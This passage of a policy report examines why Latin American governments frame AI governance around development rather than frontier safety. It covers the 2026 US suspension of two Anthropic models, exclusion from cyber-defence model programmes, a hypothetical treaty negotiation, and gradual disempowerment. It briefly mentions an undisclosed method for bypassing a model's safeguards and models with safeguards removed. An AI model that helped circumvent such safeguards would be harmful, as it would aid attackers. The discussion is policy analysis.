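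Many Latin Americans have more urgent worries than AI. In February 2026, 54% named crime and violence as a main concern, compared with 33% of people worldwide, according to Ipsos' *What Worries the World LATAM Edition* (2026). The share was 59% in Chile and 58% in Mexico. A politician with little time therefore has good reason to talk about policing before AI-enabled pathogens. Even a politician who wants to campaign on AI may choose a different AI issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them, while warnings about existential risk were the least. Campaigners would need to repeat the test in Brazil or Mexico before relying on it there.

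Voters therefore give governments a reason to put jobs and public services first, but little reason to oppose rules on AI. Argentina's government seems to have moved away from public opinion, since most people in the region want more regulation and Milei advertises less regulation. None of these results shows whether Latin Americans would support compulsory tests for frontier models, but researchers could find out with one clear survey question.

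### Testing the explanations against the cases

The table compares each explanation with the region's record. "Fits" means the explanation predicts what happened, and "against" means it predicts something else.

| Case | No developers at home | Drafters' mandates | Rights law and EU model | Foreign control | Few specialists | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional declarations | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
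| Bletchley Park and Seoul statements | Against | Fits | Little bearing | Little bearing | Partly fits | Against |
| Speeches at the UN dialogue | Fits | Against | Little bearing | Fits | Fits | Partly fits |
| Mexico's nuclear resolution | Against | Fits | Little bearing | Little bearing | Fits | Against |
| Brazil's AI bill | Against | Fits | Partly fits | Little bearing | Fits | Against |
| Refusals by Argentina and Paraguay | Little bearing | Little bearing | Little bearing | Against | Little bearing | Little bearing |
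| Safety institutions and research | Partly fits | Little bearing | Little bearing | Partly fits | Partly fits | Partly fits |

The regional declarations are consistent with every explanation, so they cannot help us choose among them. The other cases are more useful, particularly Mexico's resolution and Brazil's bill, in which Latin Americans wrote about severe or systemic risk.

The drafters' mandates and the shortage of specialists are the best-supported explanations, and they probably work together. A ministry without specialists has to accept the subjects that UNESCO, CAF or ECLAC can support, while a government with its own experts can bring its own text, as Mexico did in New York. Together they also explain why Chile could accept detailed language on severe risk in Seoul and then help prepare a regional roadmap without any. The British and Korean hosts had done the technical work for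 the Seoul text, but nobody had done it for the roadmap.

The lack of developers still works as an explanation if it is narrowed to the claim that ministries avoid demands that might annoy companies whose money and technology they want. This helps explain the speeches in Geneva, which the drafters' mandates do not explain. It is partly a guess, because a minister who keeps quiet for this reason is unlikely to admit it. Brazil's senators were willing to place duties on the same companies, so the desire for investment clearly does not always prevent such demands.

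Rights law and the European model influence how legislators describe danger, but neither prevents them from regulating models, as Brazil's example shows. Worry about foreign control explains much of what the region's texts now emphasize, including language models and shared computing power. It does not explain why governments that welcome American control of the technology lack interest in safety. The distraction argument deserves an answer on its merits, but it is the least convincing explanation of what governments have done.

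### Evidence that would settle more of it

Drafting records would help most in explaining why the Montevideo roadmap leaves out frontier models. If an early version included them and a later one didn't, someone probably objected, and the comments might identify who. If they never appeared, it is more likely that the drafters preferred other topics or didn't know enough about frontier models. The records should also show whether UNESCO and CAF wrote the first list of projects or only edited what national officials had proposed.

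Some of this may be obtainable through freedom-of-information requests in Chile and Brazil, although officials can withhold material that might damage foreign relations. A useful request would cover Chile's instructions for the Seoul and Montevideo meetings, held five months apart, and any messages between the officials responsible. If different ministries handled the two meetings and never consulted each other, that would be enough to explain the contrast.

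Interviews could distinguish between motives that are not visible in the documents. Researchers could ask negotiators whether anyone proposed a passage on severe risk, which organisation offered to write it, and whether a company or a foreign government had contacted them. They should also speak to the officials who left the EU's chapter on powerful models out of the Chilean and Colombian bills. If those officials did not know about the chapter, that would support the explanation that specialists are in short supply. If they feared losing a data centre, that would support the narrower version of the first explanation.

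A small experiment would be even better. A foundation or a friendly government could pay for a frontier-risk specialist in each of a few digital ministries, chosen at random from those that apply, and compare their proposals over the next two years with those of the applicants not chosen. If the two groups' proposals did not differ, lack of expertise was not the main obstacle.

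## What the framing gains and costs the region in safety negotiations

In late 2026, the decisions that mattered most for advanced AI models were made through company promises to the White House, US government control over releases, talks between Washington and Beijing, and the European Union's law. Latin American governments have no vote in any of these. Their emphasis on development and inclusion has won them allies and some offers of technology, but critics think it has also kept them away from safety decisions.

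### Where companies and governments decide

| Forum | What it covers | What Latin American governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Company commitments to the White House | Safety teams, auditors, technical controls and board reviews at six companies | Ask the companies for results |
| US control over releases | Government tests before release, and export controls | Ask Washington or the companies for access |
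| US–China talks | AI policy between the two countries with most frontier developers | Lobby either side |
| EU AI Act | Legal duties for developers that sell models in Europe | Copy the rules, or ask developers for the documents they prepare under them |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). They have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the dated commitments involves a foreign government. Peru's health ministry could ask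 OpenAI for its auditor's findings, but OpenAI would not have to send them.

The US government also tests models itself. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give its Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to new models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A wider framework for reviewing frontier models followed an executive order in June, and the Center for American Progress argues that it amounts to licensing in practice. The framework is confidential, and in September American campaigners wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials in Santiago or Brasília presumably don't have access to it either.

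The talks between the United States and China are just as closed. Brazil's Senate news service reported in October that the two governments had recently met and ruled out regulating AI. Any limits they agreed on would cover most of the world's frontier developers, and Latin American governments would learn about them afterwards.

The EU's law is the easiest of the four to use from outside, since its text is public and developers that sell in Europe must already produce the paperwork it requires. But only member states vote on the EU's AI Board. When the EU postponed the law's duties for high-risk uses, the Latin American legislators who had copied them had no say.

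### The withdrawal of two models in June

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Users in Latin America therefore lost access, and most of them would have lost it even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans.

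It is harder to say how many people in the region lost access, because Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people but gave no regional figures. In Chile, 24horas' *Anthropic suspende a nivel global sus modelos de IA* (2026) reported that users and companies around the world had lost the tools, and connected this to the debate on technological sovereignty.

The government was apparently concerned about safety. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also complained that the order gave no details. A Latin American government trying to judge who was right would have had even less information.

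The ban on Mythos 5 was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Lawfare. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let a list of "trusted partners" use the model again, Tech Policy Press reported. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban had also shut out cyber defenders from partner countries.

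The practical damage was probably modest, because Anthropic's other models stayed online and rival companies kept selling theirs. A clinic whose chatbot ran on Fable 5 could have switched to another model, though it should have repeated its tests in Spanish and Quechua before letting patients use the new one. ECLAC's advice to have several suppliers would have worked well here, but would have failed if the order had covered every American developer.

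### What the framing gains

The framing's clearest gain is broad support at the UN. When Latin American delegations ask for training, finance and a say in decisions, they are asking for what the Group of 77 already wants, so they start with about two-thirds of the UN's members on their side. A delegation that proposed compulsory testing of frontier models would first have to persuade many of those countries, and then China, with which the group usually negotiates. UN votes cannot force developers to test their models, but they did create the scientific panel on AI.

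Governments can also bargain for computing power and skills, and American officials have begun to use the region's own vocabulary. At the New Delhi summit they promoted "sovereign AI technologies" for allies, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the offer, in which partner countries would build on American chips, cloud services and models but keep sensitive data at home. Their leading AI companies could join the export packages, American development and export banks would help with finance, and a new Tech Corps within the Peace Corps would send people to help.

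This offers the region things it has asked for, but it increases dependence on one supplier country and may also come with a position on regulation. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama were due to join Pax Silica in late June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The ban on foreign users of Anthropic's two models was still in force that week.

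By August, 25 governments had signed the pact's main declaration and 35 had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) probably describes the same statement, in which governments commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. A country that signed it could still support safety rules, but other negotiators could fairly ask how those rules fit with that commitment. They can check who signed, because the State Department published the full list in June.

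Supporters of the framing also hope it will earn the region credit as a broker between rich and poor countries. There is good precedent for this, since Brazil hosted the 1992 Earth Summit and the 2025 climate conference, and Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the UN panel. But the agreement Costa Rica helped broker was about procedure, such as who appoints the experts. Brokering a limit on computing power would take staff who could spot loopholes, such as wording that lets a developer split one large training run into two smaller ones.

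A regional broker would also need someone to speak for the region. For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues asked experts which institution should anchor regional AI governance. Most of those working on Latin America chose ECLAC or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, in nearly equal numbers. More than half rated the chance of meaningful convergence on AI standards within two to three years at only 2 out of 5. The percentages suggest that just nine people answered, but ministers' difficulty in meeting every year also suggests that convergence is unlikely soon.

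### What the framing costs

In September 2026, officials from seven Latin American countries reported difficulty getting access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's public models have safeguards that make them less useful to hackers. Its Glasswing programme lets approved organisations use versions without those safeguards to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Engineers with access told Folha that these models find vulnerabilities up to ten times faster. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. Folha reported that the only public authorities with access to either programme were American and European.

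Being left out can make a country less safe than before. Suppose a software company uses Mythos to find a flaw in a program that hospitals use, and publishes a fix. Attackers compare the old and new versions to work out what the flaw was. Rodolfo Avelino, a computer scientist at the Brazilian university Insper, told Folha that this takes days, and often only hours. A hospital in Recife that installs updates once a month would then be exposed to attacks through a flaw that few people knew about the week before.

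Brazil did try to gain access. Two officials told Folha that Anthropic's representatives had referred the decision to the company's top management, and Brazil's consulate in San Francisco made no progress either. OpenAI held that the American government should lead such cooperation. At the UN that month, Lula complained that "techno-oligarchs" were acting without regard to the scientific panel.

But the development and inclusion framing only partly explains who was left out. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and El Salvador had no access either, although they belong to Pax Silica and the White House had said members would get priority for American technology. If Folha is right that only American and European authorities were given access, Japan, Singapore and Kenya were also left out, despite belonging to the international network that tests models. The companies say they gave access to American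 allies but do not name them, so the list may be longer than Folha knew.

The experience of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, suggests that the framing does affect how prepared a government is to obtain and secure a model. Even with specialist staff, ENISA needed more than two months to meet Anthropic's security standards. A Latin American government that has hired nobody to work on model safety would need longer, and might not know which version of a model to ask for or how to keep it secure. Decisions in Washington and San Francisco account for most of the region's exclusion, but years of putting other subjects ahead of safety left it poorly prepared to contest those decisions.

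Companies outside the region also set safety rules that affect it. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' data to study attempts to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but a clinic's chatbot data may include patients' symptoms and prescriptions, which a Latin American ministry would much rather not leave with a foreign company for a month. The ministry can accept the rule or choose another model. If its officials had regular contact with the people who design such safeguards, they could at least have argued for an exception for health data.

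### A draft treaty with five clauses

The balance between gains and costs would become clearer in a real negotiation. Suppose governments start work on a treaty with these clauses:

- Outside experts must test the most capable models before release, for help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- Developers must report serious incidents to an international office within days.
- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, needs a licence.
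- International inspectors may visit large data centres to check that developers comply.
- Countries with frontier developers must share technology and training with those that have none.

No government has taken a position on this invented draft. The table is an inference from what the four governments have signed, voted for, proposed and refused.

| Clause | Brazil | Mexico | Chile | Argentina |
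|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Back | Back | Bargain | Refuse |
| Incident reporting | Back | Back | Back | Bargain |
| Licence above a threshold | Bargain | Bargain | Bargain | Refuse |
| International inspection | Bargain | Back | Bargain | Refuse |
| Sharing of technology | Back | Back | Back | Bargain |

Brazil's senators have already voted to make developers document their tests, and at Seoul, Mexico accepted a role for governments in managing frontier risks. Chile accepted the same text under a different president, but its current government has joined Pax Silica and talks about governance "not born out of fear", so it would probably ask for lighter tests. Argentina has refused much weaker texts.

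Incident reporting should be the easiest clause to agree on. Brazil's bill would require it, and Chile's 2024 cybersecurity law already makes operators of essential services report serious attacks. Even Argentina might accept a voluntary version, since it agreed in Madrid to a regional early-warning network for disasters.

A licence is harder, because Brazil worries about a few companies controlling the most advanced AI, and a licence could protect the companies that are already ahead. Mexican and Chilean politicians who hope for developers of their own would share that worry. At this threshold, the worry would be misplaced for now. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (small pieces of text) it learns from. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama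 3, this gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 6% of the threshold. Latam-GPT's additional training on regional text would still leave it far below the threshold. Negotiators who knew this could drop the objection and ask for something in return.

Latin American countries' positions on nuclear inspections suggest how they might respond to the fourth clause. Mexico and Chile have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors wider access to sites and information. Brazil and Argentina have not, although they have inspected each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency since the 1990s. Brazil would probably want inspectors to have the same access to American data centres as to its own. Chile wants foreign data centres and might worry that inspections would deter their owners. Argentina's present government would almost certainly refuse,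 given its complaints about UN authority.

Brazil, Mexico and Chile have all asked for technology or capacity in some form, so they would support the last clause. Mexico would need to be careful about the details, because its trade agreement with the United States and Canada generally bars governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of sale. Argentina accepted voluntary technology transfer in the G20's Maceió declaration but would probably not accept compulsory transfer.

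The likely deal is an exchange between the third and fifth clauses. Brazil could accept licences if licensed developers paid into a fund for training and testing centres and gave approved cyber defenders in poorer countries supervised access to their best models. Nobody would have to hand over a model that could then spread uncontrollably. The experts in Ebner and colleagues' study thought capacity-building and incident reporting were among the most feasible kinds of cooperation, and sharing model details and computing power the least feasible. The region would therefore probably gain skills well before it gained computing power.

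These guesses are firmest for Argentina's refusals and weakest for Chile, whose record is mixed. Elections could make any of them wrong. The United States might also offer one of the four a trade concession to stay out, and their records on AI don't show how they would respond.

### Gradual disempowerment and dependency

Some advocates want to combine the development and safety framings. The most useful argument for this is Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without any machine seizing power.

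Companies now need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does more of that work, people have less power to force change by withholding their labour or taxes. One loss of power can lead to another. Companies that no longer need many workers may use their wealth to influence governments, and governments that collect most of their revenue from those companies may pay less attention to voters. Each step can look reasonable to whoever takes it, since an agency that keeps slower human staff falls behind one that replaces them with AI.

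Latin Americans have seen something similar with oil. A government that lives on oil exports, as Venezuela's has for long periods, depends less on its citizens' taxes and has less reason to listen to them. Dependency theorists also describe a loss of control that happens through ordinary trade and investment, without an invasion. A minister who accepts that account can see why loss of control matters even without a scenario involving rogue machines.

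The objection is that dependency and disempowerment look alike but need different remedies. Suppose Colombia's tax agency replaces most of its auditors with a foreign model. Someone worried about dependency would want a Colombian or regional model to do the work, while someone worried about disempowerment would want to keep enough human auditors to check the system and overrule it. If the agency buys the regional model and still dismisses the auditors, it solves the first problem but not the second. It might even make the second worse, because officials tend to ask fewer questions about a system their own country built.

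The conflict is sharper internationally. Concern about dependency favors spreading advanced AI to more countries as fast as possible, while concern about disempowerment favors slowing its adoption wherever people cannot yet supervise it, including at home. The same minister could cite dependency to attack the draft treaty's licensing clause and disempowerment to defend it.

Some measures serve both purposes. A public agency can insist on the ability to switch suppliers, keep staff who could do the work without the system, and guarantee that citizens can appeal to a person with the power to change a decision. These measures cost much less than a supercomputer. But they protect people from losing influence within one agency, and do little to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

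Some Brazilian safety advocates prefer to begin with methods. They invoke *antropofagia*, the idea in Oswald de Andrade's 1928 manifesto that Brazilian artists should devour foreign influences and turn them into something of their own. Applied to AI, this means taking techniques from safety research and rebuilding them for local languages and dangers, as MiJaBench did with attacks on a model's safeguards. This approach avoids some of the trouble over remedies, because a test of whether safeguards hold in Guaraní is useful to both a Paraguayan clinic and the developer in California. Its weakness is that people can choose which parts to adopt, as most of the region's legislators did with the EU's AI Act.
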